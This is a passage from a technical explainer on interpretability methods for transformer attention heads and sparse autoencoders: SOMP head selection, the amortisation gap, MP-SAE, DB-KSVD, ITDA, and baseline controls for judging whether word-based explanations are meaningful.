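On TET, flipping 32 heads selected by SOMP halved the number of toxic responses, while flipping the same number selected by the logit lens reduced it by about a third. With 8 heads, the logit lens did slightly better than SOMP. On RTP, flipping 32 SOMP-selected heads instead of 16 made almost no difference.

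Basile and colleagues also counted toxic words held back from the dictionary. On TET with 32 heads, the count fell to 0.56 of its original level with the heads SOMP chose and to 0.59 with those the logit lens chose, so most of SOMP's advantage disappears by this measure. On RTP with 8 heads, the count didn't fall. The reductions with more heads are good evidence that the heads affect toxic language beyond the words in the dictionary.

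Both measures count toxicity but not coherence, so a model that produced nonsense would also score well. Incoherence is less likely to be the whole explanation, because flipping 32 random heads reduced toxicity by only 5% on TET and increased it on RTP. Maiorca suggests that the increase occurs because the random sets exclude the toxic heads, so flipping the random sets disrupts heads that counteract toxicity. That would be consistent with the RTP result, but it doesn't explain the small decrease on TET.

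### Naming what is in an image

LLaVA-NeXT-7B is a vision-language model built on Mistral-7B. An image encoder turns the picture into vectors, which the language model processes together with the text. Basile and colleagues selected heads in the language model using the heads' outputs at the image patches and the tokens of each dataset's class names. They flipped 16 heads and asked the model to classify images. The accuracies are relative to the unmodified model.

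| Dataset | SOMP | Logit lens | Random (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.28 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.25 | 0.27 | 1.00 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.93 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| RESISC45 (aerial and satellite images) | 0.82 | 1.03 | 1.00 |
| DTD (textures) | 0.94 | 1.04 | 0.99 |

The results are weakest for textures. Flipping 8 of the heads SOMP selected left texture accuracy at 1.01, and accuracy fell substantially, to 0.58, only when 32 were flipped. Basile and colleagues suggest that more heads can serve the same function in this task. The unusual names of textures may also contribute, because the model's vocabulary may split many of them into fragments that are poor guides to the concept.

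An answer counted as correct only if it matched the class name exactly. The experiment therefore can't show whether a model no longer recognises a digit or still recognises it but no longer writes the right label.

Of the top 16 heads for MNIST, 13 were also among the top 16 for SVHN, but none were among those for EuroSAT or RESISC45. Flipping the digit heads had almost no effect on RESISC45 or textures, so these heads are unlikely to be important for every classification task. Flipping SVHN's heads reduced MNIST accuracy further (to 0.12) than flipping MNIST's own heads did.

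Digit heads also lowered accuracy on traffic signs, to 0.53 with MNIST's heads and 0.40 with SVHN's. Basile and colleagues attribute this to the numbers on many signs. However, EuroSAT's heads lowered it to 0.61 and RESISC45's to 0.67, although satellite images contain no numbers. With 32 heads, accuracy on traffic signs was about the same for RESISC45's heads (0.17) as for SVHN's (0.16). Numbers may explain part of the drop, but LLaVA's answers about traffic signs seem easy to disrupt in general, perhaps because a label of several words leaves more room for a mismatch.

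### Removing and adding colour words

The clearest results come from image captioning. Basile and colleagues had LLaVA describe photographs from Flickr30k, a dataset of images with human-written captions, and counted the words for colours, sentiments and quantities. They measured caption quality with CIDEr, a score for agreement with the human captions. The table shows the results of flipping 16 heads, relative to the unmodified model.

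| Concept | Words, SOMP | Words, logit lens | Words, random (median) | Caption quality, SOMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | 0.18 | 0.76 | 1.15 | 0.91 |
| Sentiments | 0.10 | 1.23 | 1.32 | 0.98 |
| Quantity | 0.10 | 1.08 | 1.03 | 0.83 |

For a photograph of a dachshund in a pink sweater, the modified model wrote "sweater" without "pink". Flipping the heads that SOMP selected removed more than 80% of the colour words, while caption quality fell by only 9%. Quality would have fallen further if the change had simply damaged the model. Since the ranking ignores signs, flipping the heads could also have increased the number of colour words. The decrease suggests that the selected heads, taken together, normally promote colour words.

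This test used the same keywords to select the heads and to measure the outcome, so it is easier to pass than the one with held-back toxic words. If a late head writes along the rows for "red" and "blue", flipping it lowers the scores of those words almost by construction.

Basile and colleagues also multiplied the heads' outputs by 5. With 16 heads, colour words rose to 1.39 times their original number, quantity words to 1.50 times and sentiment words to almost 5 times, with caption quality at 0.90 or higher. The heads chosen with the logit lens had a comparable effect only for colours (1.27 times).

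A caption with more words for a concept isn't necessarily more accurate. Amplifying the quantity heads changed "Two women walking dogs on leashes" to "Three people walking two dogs on leashes", so at least one of the captions has the wrong number of people. Suppressing the same heads changed "Two men holding a large check" to "Man holding a check". The heads influence whether the model mentions a quantity, but these examples are no evidence that they track the correct one.

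### Gemma 3 and words made of several tokens

On Gemma 3, a vision-language model from Google, SOMP at first ranked the wrong heads highest for sentiments. Many words consist of several tokens, some of which are single letters or short fragments. When the dictionary included these tokens, SOMP selected heads that specialise in writing individual letters. Basile and colleagues solved this by keeping only sentiment words that are a single token.

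The score doesn't reveal this error. A head that writes letters of the alphabet gets high explained variance because its outputs lie in the span of the dictionary, even though the dictionary no longer represents the concept. Names of countries and textures can also be split into fragments, so it makes sense to inspect the tokens before ranking the heads, or to use only single-token words.

Larger sets of heads also gave worse results in Gemma 3. Flipping 8 colour heads reduced colour words to 0.33 of their original number, but flipping 32 left them at 1.06. Flipping 32 random heads reduced them to 0.27, but only because the captions as a whole got worse, with quality falling to 0.25. A word count is therefore hard to interpret without a measure of caption quality. Basile and colleagues found that 8 heads usually worked better than 16 or 32 in Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5-VL, another vision-language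 model, which they attribute to these models having fewer heads. For these models, they report only settings in which SOMP's heads kept caption quality above half its original level, which leaves out the worst failures.

The results on image classification were more consistent across models. Flipping 16 heads lowered MNIST accuracy to 0.26 in a larger LLaVA model, 0.01 in Gemma 3 and 0.12 in Qwen2.5-VL, while flipping random heads had almost no effect. The number of heads needed still varied, as flipping 8 heads lowered accuracy to 0.25 in Gemma 3 but only to 0.97 in the larger LLaVA model.

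### Other ways to score heads

As of October 2026, no independent group seems to have repeated these experiments. A related paper, *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026), also scores heads by what they write in the direction of unembedding rows. Its method, LOCOS, looks for heads that retrieve an answer from a passage in a long text, even when the passage doesn't state it word for word. For example, a head may read "Paris" and write "France".

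LOCOS compares how much a head adds to the logit of the correct answer when it reads from the relevant passage with how much it adds when it reads from elsewhere. The comparison cancels anything the head adds regardless of position, such as a general preference for common words. It also keeps the sign, which SOMP's ranking discards. But LOCOS requires a known answer and a known location for each example, whereas SOMP's ranking requires only a list of words. LOCOS would be a useful baseline for the country experiment if each question came with a passage that contained the answer.

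*Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) casts more doubt on whether heads specialise, although it studied a vision transformer, not a language model. It measured how unevenly contributions to the output were spread over 12 heads and over random groupings of the same dimensions. Contributions were only slightly more uneven across the real heads, and the difference was smaller than the variation across the dataset. The paper concludes that the heads are minimally specialised.

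That measure describes how concentrated the contributions are across all the heads, so a few specialised heads among many unspecialised ones might hardly affect it. Basile and colleagues flipped only the highest-scoring heads in Mistral-7B, at most 32 of 1,024, or about 3%. Their results are compatible with most heads having no role that a short list of words could describe.

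## Matching pursuit with learned dictionaries

A list of words can be unclear because the dictionary lacks the directions that the head uses. This is less likely with a learned dictionary, which is usually learned with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). But an SAE chooses the atoms for a given vector by a quicker, less careful method than OMP.

### All the coefficients in one pass

An SAE consists of an encoder, which computes the coefficients, and a decoder, which holds the atoms. For a representation x, they compute

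w = σ((x − b)E + c)

reconstruction = wD + b

Here D is the dictionary, usually with many more atoms than dimensions. E is a second matrix with one column of weights per atom, b and c are learned offsets, and σ is an activation function that sets most scores to zero. ReLU sets negative scores to zero, JumpReLU also removes positive scores below a threshold, and TopK keeps only the K highest. Gradient descent adjusts both matrices and the offsets to reduce the squared error over a large set of representations, often with a penalty on the coefficients.

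The encoder scores every atom once and computes no residual, which causes errors when atoms overlap. In the earlier example, x = 2 car + red, if the encoder's weights are the atoms themselves and the offsets are zero, "red" scores 2.2, of which 1 comes from "red" itself and 1.2 from its overlap with "car". "Automobile" scores 2.5, all of it from overlap with the atoms in x. A TopK encoder with K = 2 therefore keeps "car" and "automobile", and its reconstruction, 2.6 car + 2.5 automobile, misses x by 2.62, almost the length of x itself (2.72). Matching pursuit avoids this error because it subtracts "car" before it scores the other atoms again.

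A trained encoder can do better, because its weights don't have to equal the atoms. The weights (0, 1.25, 0) are perpendicular to both "car" and "automobile", so they give "red" a score of exactly 1. Such weights exist for all three atoms because the atoms are linearly independent. When atoms outnumber dimensions, the encoder has to rely on its offsets and activation function instead. In the earlier example of five directions in a plane, an offset of −0.31 removes the traces that a feature of strength 1 leaves on its neighbours. But at strength 2 the traces double, so the same offset removes only half of each trace.

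### The amortisation gap

*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves that a single pass cannot solve this problem in general. An encoder amortises the search for coefficients by doing the work once, in training, instead of searching again for each input. The amortisation gap is the difference between the encoder's coefficients and the best ones that a separate search could find.

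The proof is short. Suppose that a ReLU encoder recovers every sum of up to two atoms exactly, and ignore the offsets.

1. If the input is atom 1 at strength 1, the score of atom 1 must be 1 and all other scores must be zero or negative. The same holds for atom 2.
2. If the input is the sum of the two atoms, the scores before the activation function also add up. The score of atom 1 is then 1 plus the score that it got from atom 2, which is zero or negative.
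3. That total must still be 1, so the score that atom 1 got from atom 2 must be exactly zero.
4. The same argument applies to every pair. The m × m table of scores therefore has ones on the diagonal and zeros everywhere else, so its rank is m.
5. But the encoder computes the table from vectors with only d dimensions, so its rank is at most d. If m is larger than d, this is a contradiction.

The result holds even where a better algorithm could recover the atoms according to compressed sensing theory, which studies how to recover sparse signals from few measurements. However, it is a worst-case result, so it shows that some sums go wrong, but not how many or by how much. O'Neill and colleagues point out that earlier theorems still allow a one-pass encoder to recover most random sparse sums if its weights start close enough to the true dictionary. The argument also doesn't apply to an encoder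 with more layers, because its scores are no longer additive.

To measure the gap, they generated data from 16 known features in 8 dimensions, with 3 features active at a time, and correlated the recovered coefficients with the true ones. When every method received the true dictionary, optimising the coefficients separately for each input was the most accurate. An encoder with a hidden layer (an MLP) scored nearly 10% higher than the SAE's encoder. When the methods also had to learn the dictionary, classical sparse coding, which alternates between optimising coefficients and atoms, scored more than 10% higher on the coefficients than all the others.

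### Pursuit on a finished dictionary

Because the decoder is an ordinary dictionary, we can discard a trained encoder and run another algorithm on the atoms. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) did this with gradient pursuit. Like OMP, gradient pursuit adds one atom per round, but instead of refitting the coefficients exactly, it moves them all a single step in the direction that reduces the error fastest. The paper calls SAEs a weak sparse approximation algorithm and uses gradient pursuit as a stronger baseline. Researchers can also choose the number of atoms after training, so they can measure the error for any number of atoms with a single dictionary.

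A better fit doesn't guarantee more interpretable atoms, and some researchers had expected the opposite. According to the Stanford AI Lab, Bricken and colleagues had two reasons for choosing SAEs over older methods when they first applied SAEs to language models in 2023. SAEs could handle very large datasets, and iterative methods might be "too strong", finding features in the representations that the model can't access. The network has to extract its features with simple operations, so it may not be able to use a feature that takes a long search to find.

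O'Neill and colleagues tested interpretability on GPT-2 Small. They trained three methods on representations from layer 9, each with its own dictionary of 16,896 atoms in 768 dimensions. For each of 500 random atoms per method, they gave GPT-4o the tokens with the highest coefficients and had it explain the atom. A second copy used the explanation to predict which new examples would activate the atom. They scored these predictions with F1, which combines the share of positive predictions that were right with the share of activating examples that were found.

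| Method | Squared error (normalised) | Average number of active atoms | Median F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 0.061 | 36 | about 0.6 |
| Autoencoder with an MLP encoder | 0.055 | 31 | 0.83 |
| Iterative sparse coding | 0.070 | about 19 | about 0.6 |

The stronger encoders didn't make atoms harder to explain, and the MLP made them easier to explain. Iterative sparse coding, the method closest to matching pursuit, brought no improvement, but O'Neill and colleagues think they tuned their implementation poorly. They didn't test newer SAEs such as TopK.

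An F1 of 0.6 is also weaker than it seems, because a predictor that labels every example "active" gets 0.67 if half of the examples activate the atom. Nor does the test resolve the concern about overly strong methods, since it measures whether an explanation predicts an atom's coefficients, and the network might not use that atom.

Two 2026 studies reviewed by Vafaii and colleagues suggest that better inference can help, but only within the limits of the dictionary. In controlled experiments, Barin-Pacela and colleagues ran FISTA, a standard solver for the ℓ1 problem, on fixed SAE dictionaries and still failed to recover the true features, which suggests that the atoms themselves were wrong. If training has produced an atom for "ripe fruit" instead of separate atoms for "red" and "apple", no search over the finished dictionary can recover the missing pair. On the language model Pythia-160M,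 however, Sun and colleagues found that optimising coefficients for each input made the atoms more selective for target concepts and generally more effective in interventions.

### Matching pursuit inside the encoder

The other option is to use pursuit during training, so that the atoms adapt to it. MP-SAE replaces the encoder with a fixed number T of rounds of matching pursuit on x − b. The same atoms produce the scores and the reconstruction, so MP-SAE needs no matrix E and has half as many parameters. Gradients can pass through each round, so training can adjust the atoms according to the error after all T rounds.

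A round of matching pursuit never increases the error, whatever the dictionary, so it is safe to change the number of rounds after training. A TopK encoder has no such guarantee. In the example with "car" and "automobile", its error rises from 0.8 with K = 1 to 2.62 with K = 2.

*From Flat to Hierarchical* reports the same difference on real representations, taken from a small language model trained on children's stories. The error of a TopK SAE trained with 100 active atoms fell until it used 100 and then rose steeply, while MP-SAE's error kept falling. Early in training, though, MP-SAE's error levelled off after some number of rounds. Extra rounds of matching pursuit are guaranteed not to increase the error, but they reduce it only if the dictionary contains useful atoms.

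On four vision models, including CLIP, MP-SAE explained more variance than the other SAEs at similar numbers of active atoms. Costa and colleagues also found that, on handwritten digits with ten active atoms, MP-SAE kept improving as the dictionary grew, while the other SAEs levelled off. The first atoms MP-SAE chose tended to look like whole digits, and later ones added pen strokes. This order is expected because a pursuit algorithm first picks the atom that removes the most error, which usually captures the overall shape.

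### Features in a hierarchy

Some features occur only together with a more general one. For example, "dog" never appears without "animal". SAEs often handle such pairs badly. Suppose the two directions are perpendicular and x = animal + dog. Representing x with separate atoms takes two coefficients of 1, but a merged atom halfway between them takes a single coefficient of 1.41. A penalty on the coefficients therefore favors merging. The "dog" atom then contains part of "animal", and the "animal" atom stays at zero for dogs. Researchers call this feature absorption. It makes the names given to atoms unreliable, because an atom that seems to mean "animal" means "animal other than a dog".

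*From Flat to Hierarchical* tests four kinds of SAE on artificial data with this structure. Of the 20 features in the data, 11 are parents, and three of these have three children each. A child can be active only when its parent is, and two children of the same parent are never active together. Parents and children have perpendicular directions, while features on the same level may overlap. The researchers varied this overlap and compared the learned atoms with the true ones.

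With little overlap, the ReLU SAE and a TopK variant absorbed parents into children. A Matryoshka SAE must reconstruct each input several times, first from a small group of atoms and then from larger ones, so that general features come first. It sometimes avoided absorption but gave sibling features directions that partly opposed each other. MP-SAE recovered all the features at cosine similarities of 0 and 0.3. At 0.6 it recovered only part of the overlap between siblings, and at 0.9 every method did badly.

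MP-SAE has a plausible advantage: after it subtracts "animal", the residual of a dog picture contains only "dog", so a separate "dog" atom fits it perfectly. But the experiment doesn't isolate this advantage. The other SAEs had to match a target of 1.36 active atoms on average, while MP-SAE kept adding atoms until the residual was small, so its training favoured merged atoms less. The data also had 20 dimensions for 20 features, so a one-pass encoder with the right weights could read each feature exactly. The one-pass encoders therefore failed because training led them to the wrong atoms, not because of the amortisation gap.

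When trained on representations from models such as CLIP, which encode both images and captions, MP-SAE learned many atoms that responded to both. Standard SAEs mostly learned atoms that respond to only one of the two, as expected from the gap between image and text vectors that SpLiCE had to correct. The researchers suggest that MP-SAE's first rounds remove whatever is specific to images or captions, and later rounds find the shared content.

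They present MP-SAE as a way to study hierarchical features, not as a generally superior SAE. Later results from Vafaii and colleagues support that caution. On the language model Gemma-2-2B, MP-SAEs gave better reconstructions than the one-pass SAEs in the comparison but did worse on sparse probing, which measures how well a few atoms predict a known concept. The MP-SAEs also took much longer to train.

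### Updating coefficients and atoms in turn

Dictionary learning is older than SAEs, and its best-known algorithm, KSVD, already uses pursuit. It alternates between two steps:

1. Keep the atoms fixed and run a pursuit algorithm on every example to get its coefficients.
2. Go through the atoms one by one. For each atom, take the examples that use it, subtract the contributions of all their other atoms, and replace the atom with the direction that best fits what is left.

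The best-fitting direction is the first singular vector of the residuals, which is also their first principal component if we don't subtract the mean. K-SVD resembles k-means clustering, except that each example belongs to several clusters.

Standard KSVD is too slow for language models. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *DB-KSVD*, estimate that it would take over 30 days to learn a dictionary of 4,096 atoms from 2.6 million Gemma-2-2B representations. Their version takes about 8 minutes. It computes the dot products between atoms before running matching pursuit, processes examples in batches, and updates many atoms in parallel. Each parallel update doesn't account for the changes other processors are making at the same time. This alters the algorithm slightly, but it hardly slowed convergence.

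They compared the dictionaries with those of several SAEs on SAEBench, a benchmark for learned dictionaries. Its measures include:

- how well a language model predicts text when reconstructions replace its representations
- how easily another language model can explain the atoms
- how much absorption occurs
- how well a few atoms predict a known concept

DB-KSVD beat the original ReLU SAE on the six evaluation measures, except for explainability and one sparse-probing setting. It was also generally competitive with newer SAEs, except on explainability.

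Many of DB-KSVD's atoms had a near-duplicate, with a cosine similarity close to 1, which may be why they were harder to explain. When two atoms are nearly identical, a tiny difference decides which one matching pursuit selects, so which examples activate each atom is partly arbitrary. Valentin and colleagues suspect a connection of this kind. When they made DB-KSVD fit small groups of atoms before larger ones, as in a Matryoshka SAE, the atoms overlapped much less and became easier to explain, though reconstructions got slightly worse on the text-prediction measure.

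The results were a little different for DINOv2-B, a vision model. With 32 atoms per image, DB-KSVD explained 81.7% of the variance and an SAE explained 79.4%. Their explainability scores were about equal (0.802 and 0.797), but the SAE was better at predicting a concept from one atom (0.932 against 0.893).

Valentin and colleagues suggest that two such different methods reach similar scores because both are close to the theoretical limit. That is possible, but both also assume that each representation is a sparse sum of fixed directions. If that assumption limits their scores, a method without it could do better. The comparison does show that the SAE's one-pass encoder lowers its scores less on these benchmarks than the worst-case theorem might suggest.

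### Stored activations as atoms

*Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed, 2025) builds its dictionary from representations that the network has produced, instead of optimising the atoms. It starts with a few common representations and goes through the training data. For each new representation, it runs a pursuit algorithm with the current dictionary, and if the squared error is above a threshold, it rescales the representation to length 1 and adds it as an atom. (The text describes matching pursuit, but the pseudocode calls OMP, so anyone reproducing the results should check the code.) A lower threshold gives a larger dictionary and a better fit.

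Each atom is labeled with the prompt and token that produced it. An ITDA dictionary for layer 40 of Llama 3.1 70B had 17,939 atoms. One came from the token "surprising" and had its largest coefficients on words related to surprise. Another came from the token "a" but responded to offers of help with homework, which was the topic of its prompt. The label gives both the token and its context but doesn't show which matters. Leask and colleagues picked these examples by hand, so they don't show how often the labels are accurate.

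A stored representation is also a mixture. Suppose ITDA first receives 2 car + red, stores it as an atom, and then receives plain "car". The stored atom has a cosine similarity of 0.96 with "car" and leaves a squared error of 0.09. With a threshold of 0.1, "car" never enters the dictionary, and ITDA uses the red-car atom to describe every plain car. If "car" comes first, the red car leaves a squared error of 0.64, so both enter the dictionary. The order of the data affects the explanation, and Leask and colleagues think this order could be very important for language models.

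ITDA's main advantage is that it takes much less data and compute to train than SAEs. It needed about 1.2 million tokens, while the SAEs in the comparison used hundreds of millions. For GPT-2 Small, training took 8 minutes on average, compared with two to eight hours for an SAE. This made it feasible to train dictionaries for Llama models with 70 and 405 billion parameters, when the largest model with public SAEs had 27 billion. On two Pythia models, ITDA's reconstructions were generally better than those of ReLU SAEs and worse than those of TopK SAEs. On Gemma-2-2B, they were much worse than those of SAEs. Leask and colleagues recommend ITDA mainly where SAEs would take too much compute to train. *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning* (2025) applies ITDA to image generators.

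The labels can also be used to compare networks. Atoms from two models aren't directly comparable, because each model has its own coordinates, but their prompts and tokens are. Leask and colleagues divided the number of labels that two dictionaries share by the number that occur in either. They used this ratio to match layers between copies of GPT-2 trained from different random starting points. They matched layers correctly 88% of the time for the small model and 89% for the medium one, compared with 87% and 78% for the best existing method.

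### Names before or after the fit

A learned dictionary can fit the directions in the data, so it usually needs fewer atoms for the same fit quality. SpLiCE's words were often no closer to CLIP's image vectors than random atoms were, while 32 learned atoms explained about 80% of the variance in DINOv2-B. This comparison is only a rough indication because the models and measures differ, but the advantage is unsurprising, since learned dictionaries are trained to make the residual small and the English vocabulary wasn't built for that.

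Researchers usually name a learned atom by collecting the inputs with the largest coefficients and having a person or a language model describe what they share. The name can be wrong even if the atom is exactly right, because these inputs may share something that inputs with smaller coefficients lack, or because absorption may have left exceptions that none of them reveals. A missing concept tends to increase the residual of a named dictionary, though a wrong word can still fit well. The residual of a learned dictionary can be almost zero even if every name is wrong, so learned dictionaries also need a separate measure of how well the names predict the coefficients.

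Learned atoms also depend on the method. Costa and colleagues trained all their SAEs on the same handwritten digits, but the ReLU SAE learned atoms that looked like whole digits, while most of the others learned pen strokes. Neither dictionary is wrong, but we can't treat either as the list of features that the images really contain. Choosing an SAE therefore means choosing a vocabulary, much like choosing between common English words and sentences from ChatGPT for TextSpan.

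The two approaches can also work together. O'Neill and colleagues gave GPT-4o the ten tokens whose unembedding rows had the highest dot products with each atom, and the ten with the lowest. This applies top-K similarity with a named dictionary to a learned atom, and OMP could replace top-K similarity to avoid near-synonyms. SOMP could use an SAE's decoder as its dictionary and return one short list of learned atoms for a whole head. That list might fit the head better than any list of words, but each atom would still need a name, and an error in selecting or naming the atoms could make the final description wrong.

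A named dictionary is the simpler choice when the concept is chosen in advance, as in the question of which heads write country names, because the names are part of the question. A learned dictionary is more useful when nobody knows which concepts to look for.

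## Testing whether the chosen words explain anything

A list of words explains an attention head only if other lists would have done worse. Greedy selection always returns K words, the refit always finds their best coefficients, and a reader can usually find something the words have in common. So a good fit and a readable list are weak evidence that the words explain the head until we know what the same procedure produces from words unrelated to it.

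### The fit that random directions achieve

If a head's outputs vary equally in every direction of an r-dimensional space, any K independent directions in that space capture K/r of the variance, regardless of which words label them.

Random directions capture a fraction K/r on average, even though real outputs vary more in some directions than in others. Let P be the projection onto the span of K random directions. All directions are equally likely, so the average of P must be cI, a multiple of the identity matrix. The diagonal entries of P always add up to K and those of cI add up to cr, so c = K/r.

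The value of r depends on whether the method first projects its dictionary onto the space of the head's outputs. Gandelsman and colleagues do this in TextSpan, while SOMP in *Head Pursuit* uses the rows of the unembedding matrix without projecting them.

| Procedure | K | r | Random directions capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextSpan on a CLIP head | 20 | 64 | 31% |
| TextSpan on a CLIP head | 60 | 64 | 94% |
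| SOMP on a Mistral-7B head | 50 | 4,096 | 1.2% |
| The same, with tokens projected onto the head's space | 50 | 128 | 39% |

With 60 descriptions per CLIP head, real descriptions can beat random ones by at most six percentage points, so the high ImageNet accuracy at that size is very weak evidence that the sentences explain anything. With 20 descriptions, an explained variance of 35% would be close to the random baseline, and 60% would be well above it. In Mistral-7B, 50 country names that explained 10% of a head's variance would do eight times as well as random directions, even though 10% looks like a poor fit. We therefore can't compare percentages from two methods without knowing K and r for each.

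The 1.2% figure is only a rough guide, because the rows of an unembedding matrix aren't random directions. They may lie mostly in a small part of the residual stream, so 50 arbitrary tokens could capture much more or much less of a given head. A random sample of tokens is therefore a better baseline than random vectors.

### What greedy choice adds

Greedy selection can exceed K/r even with a random dictionary, by choosing atoms that happen to point in directions of high variance. For a whole head, the gain may be modest. Among 3,498 random vectors in 64 dimensions, the one closest to a given direction has a cosine similarity of about 0.44 with it. If 10% of the head's variance lies along its first principal component and the rest is evenly spread, the vector closest to that component captures about 3% of the variance, twice the average for a random vector.

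The gain is much larger when there is only one vector to explain. SITH searches a dictionary of over 1.3 million phrases for ones that add up to a singular vector in 768 dimensions. Fifty directions chosen at random would capture 6.5% of the vector's squared length. But if we replaced all the phrases with random vectors and let OMP choose among them, the best one in each round would remove about 3% of the remaining squared length. OMP would explain about 15% after five rounds and about three-quarters after 50. The reconstruction would then have a cosine similarity of almost 0.9 with the original, even though none of the chosen vectors meant anything.

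Random vectors can fit better than words because they are spread evenly over the space, while text vectors cluster. This may be why SpLiCE's words often reconstructed CLIP's image vectors no better than random atoms did. Exceeding K/r is therefore necessary but not enough to show that a list of words explains anything. A proper control lets the algorithm choose from a meaningless dictionary of the same size.

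### Random words in place of meaningful ones

Gandelsman and colleagues ran this control on TextSpan, and their ChatGPT sentences did better than random vectors and common words. This supports using those sentences as the candidate pool. But they replaced the outputs of all 64 heads at once, so the comparison can't show whether the list chosen for any one head is better than chance.

In image classification, random words can work about as well as real descriptions. *Waffling around for Performance* (2023) extended the class names that CLIP uses to classify images, either with descriptions written by a language model or with random words or strings of characters. Average accuracy over eight benchmarks was 58.56% with the descriptions and 58.57% with the random text. With two other versions of CLIP, the descriptions led by 0.2 and 0.6 percentage points. The paper suggests that most of the benefit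 may come from averaging over several prompts. The result shows that the content of these descriptions added almost nothing, but not that CLIP ignores words, since every prompt still contained the class name.

The problem is better known in research on concept bottleneck models, which are classifiers that score named concepts in one layer and predict from those scores alone in the final layer. According to *VLG-CBM* (2024), a randomly selected set of concepts can approach the accuracy of a carefully chosen one as the number of concepts grows. This can happen because, if each score is the dot product of a 512-dimensional CLIP vector with a text vector, the scores for 512 linearly independent text vectors determine the whole CLIP vector. A linear classifier can then do as much with the scores as with the CLIP vector itself, whatever the phrases mean.

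Researchers call this information leakage because the scores contain information about the class that the concept names don't account for. *VLG-CBM* proposes comparing models at the same number of effective concepts, which limits how many concepts a model uses for a prediction. This helps for the same reason that a small K helps in OMP, but it isn't sufficient. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) reports that leakage persists in VLG-CBM because the way it labels the concepts in a training image depends on the image's class. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) includes a direct control, a pool of random phrases generated without reference to the dataset.

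A concept can also be useful to a classifier when its name is plainly false, as "witch" may have been for tigers. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) lists examples that remained in the vocabularies of published bird classifiers after their developers had filtered them, including "loud, rasping voice", "a Mohs hardness of 10" and "a trackpad or mouse". SOMP can also select such a phrase if the outputs vary along its text vector.

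*Head Pursuit* reports two controls, random heads and heads ranked with the logit lens. Its main text reports no control that uses a dictionary of random words. Flipping random heads tests whether any set of heads would have had the same effect, but not whether the choice of words mattered, because some heads might rank highly for many different word lists. To test the words' effect, we could rank the heads with random tokens in place of colour words, flip the top 16, and count how many colour words disappear from the captions.

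The paper comes closest to this with an experiment that flips heads chosen for one image dataset while the model classifies another. The mixed results suggest that the class names matter, but also that heads chosen with the wrong list of class names can be ones that a task needs.

### Networks with random weights

Another control keeps the method but removes what the network has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of the same models with their weights replaced by random numbers. A language model then wrote an explanation for each of 100 atoms per SAE and used it to judge which highlighted tokens activated the atom.

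In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped. Both scored well above a further control, which gave each token a new random embedding every time it occurred and scored near chance. In the smallest models, the random networks scored lower than the trained ones.

These explanations of a random network aren't necessarily false. An atom may respond to one token because that token occurs in the text and random weights preserve the difference between tokens. The explanation then describes the input rather than anything the network learned. A measure of how many different tokens activate an atom did distinguish trained networks from random ones. In trained networks, atoms in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, while atoms in random networks still responded to only one or a few. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via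 Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) also found very little similarity between trained and randomised models in how their features relate to one another.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) instead kept a trained network and made part of the SAE random. The table shows results for one kind of SAE on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. "Probing" is the accuracy of predicting a concept from a single atom, and "editing" measures whether changing coefficients can alter one fact about a subject without altering others.

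| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Random atoms, trained encoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder, trained atoms | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Atoms kept close to random starting points | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |

Korznikov and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that their baselines match fully trained SAEs. Across three layers from two models, the trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. The baseline in the last row is also less random than it looks. Its atoms must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points, but each can still have a perpendicular part of length up to 0.6, which can point along a learned feature.

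The rows with fully random parts are more convincing. Random atoms lost only three points on probing, presumably because some of the 73,728 atoms will correlate with any concept by chance. A SOMP dictionary of 32,000 tokens has a similar number of chances to produce such a correlation.

The same researchers tested SAEs on artificial data built from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. When some features were much more common than others, three of the four kinds of SAE explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all of them among the most frequent. An SAE can therefore explain much of the variance with the wrong atoms even outside contrived examples like "ripe fruit".

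For a list of words, we can rotate the dictionary to get a similar control without retraining anything. Multiplying every atom by the same random orthogonal matrix preserves the atoms' lengths and cosine similarities, so near-synonyms stay close together, but it makes their relation to the head random. This is a fairer comparison than independent random vectors, which have no synonyms. If many rotated dictionaries also yield lists with a single theme, the theme comes from the dictionary or the selection rule.

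### Whether the list stays the same

Resampling the examples can change the list of words even if the head has a clear role. Suppose "car" scores 0.01 higher than "automobile" on average, with a standard deviation of 0.3 across examples. If we draw 1,000 examples with replacement from the original 1,000 and run SOMP again, SOMP picks "automobile" over "car" in about one in seven cases. The list's theme would stay the same, so it makes sense to measure stability for both exact words and themes.

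Little published evidence addresses this for the methods discussed so far. The two published sets of TextSpan lists agreed for CLIP's letters head but hardly at all for the "Scenery" head. *Head Pursuit* selected largely the same heads from two datasets of digits. This suggests that the choice of heads can stay largely the same when the images change a lot, but it doesn't show whether "December" would still be the first word chosen for the months head with other questions.

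Stability doesn't prove a list correct either. If redness and apples usually occur together, resampling will return "ripe fruit" every time.

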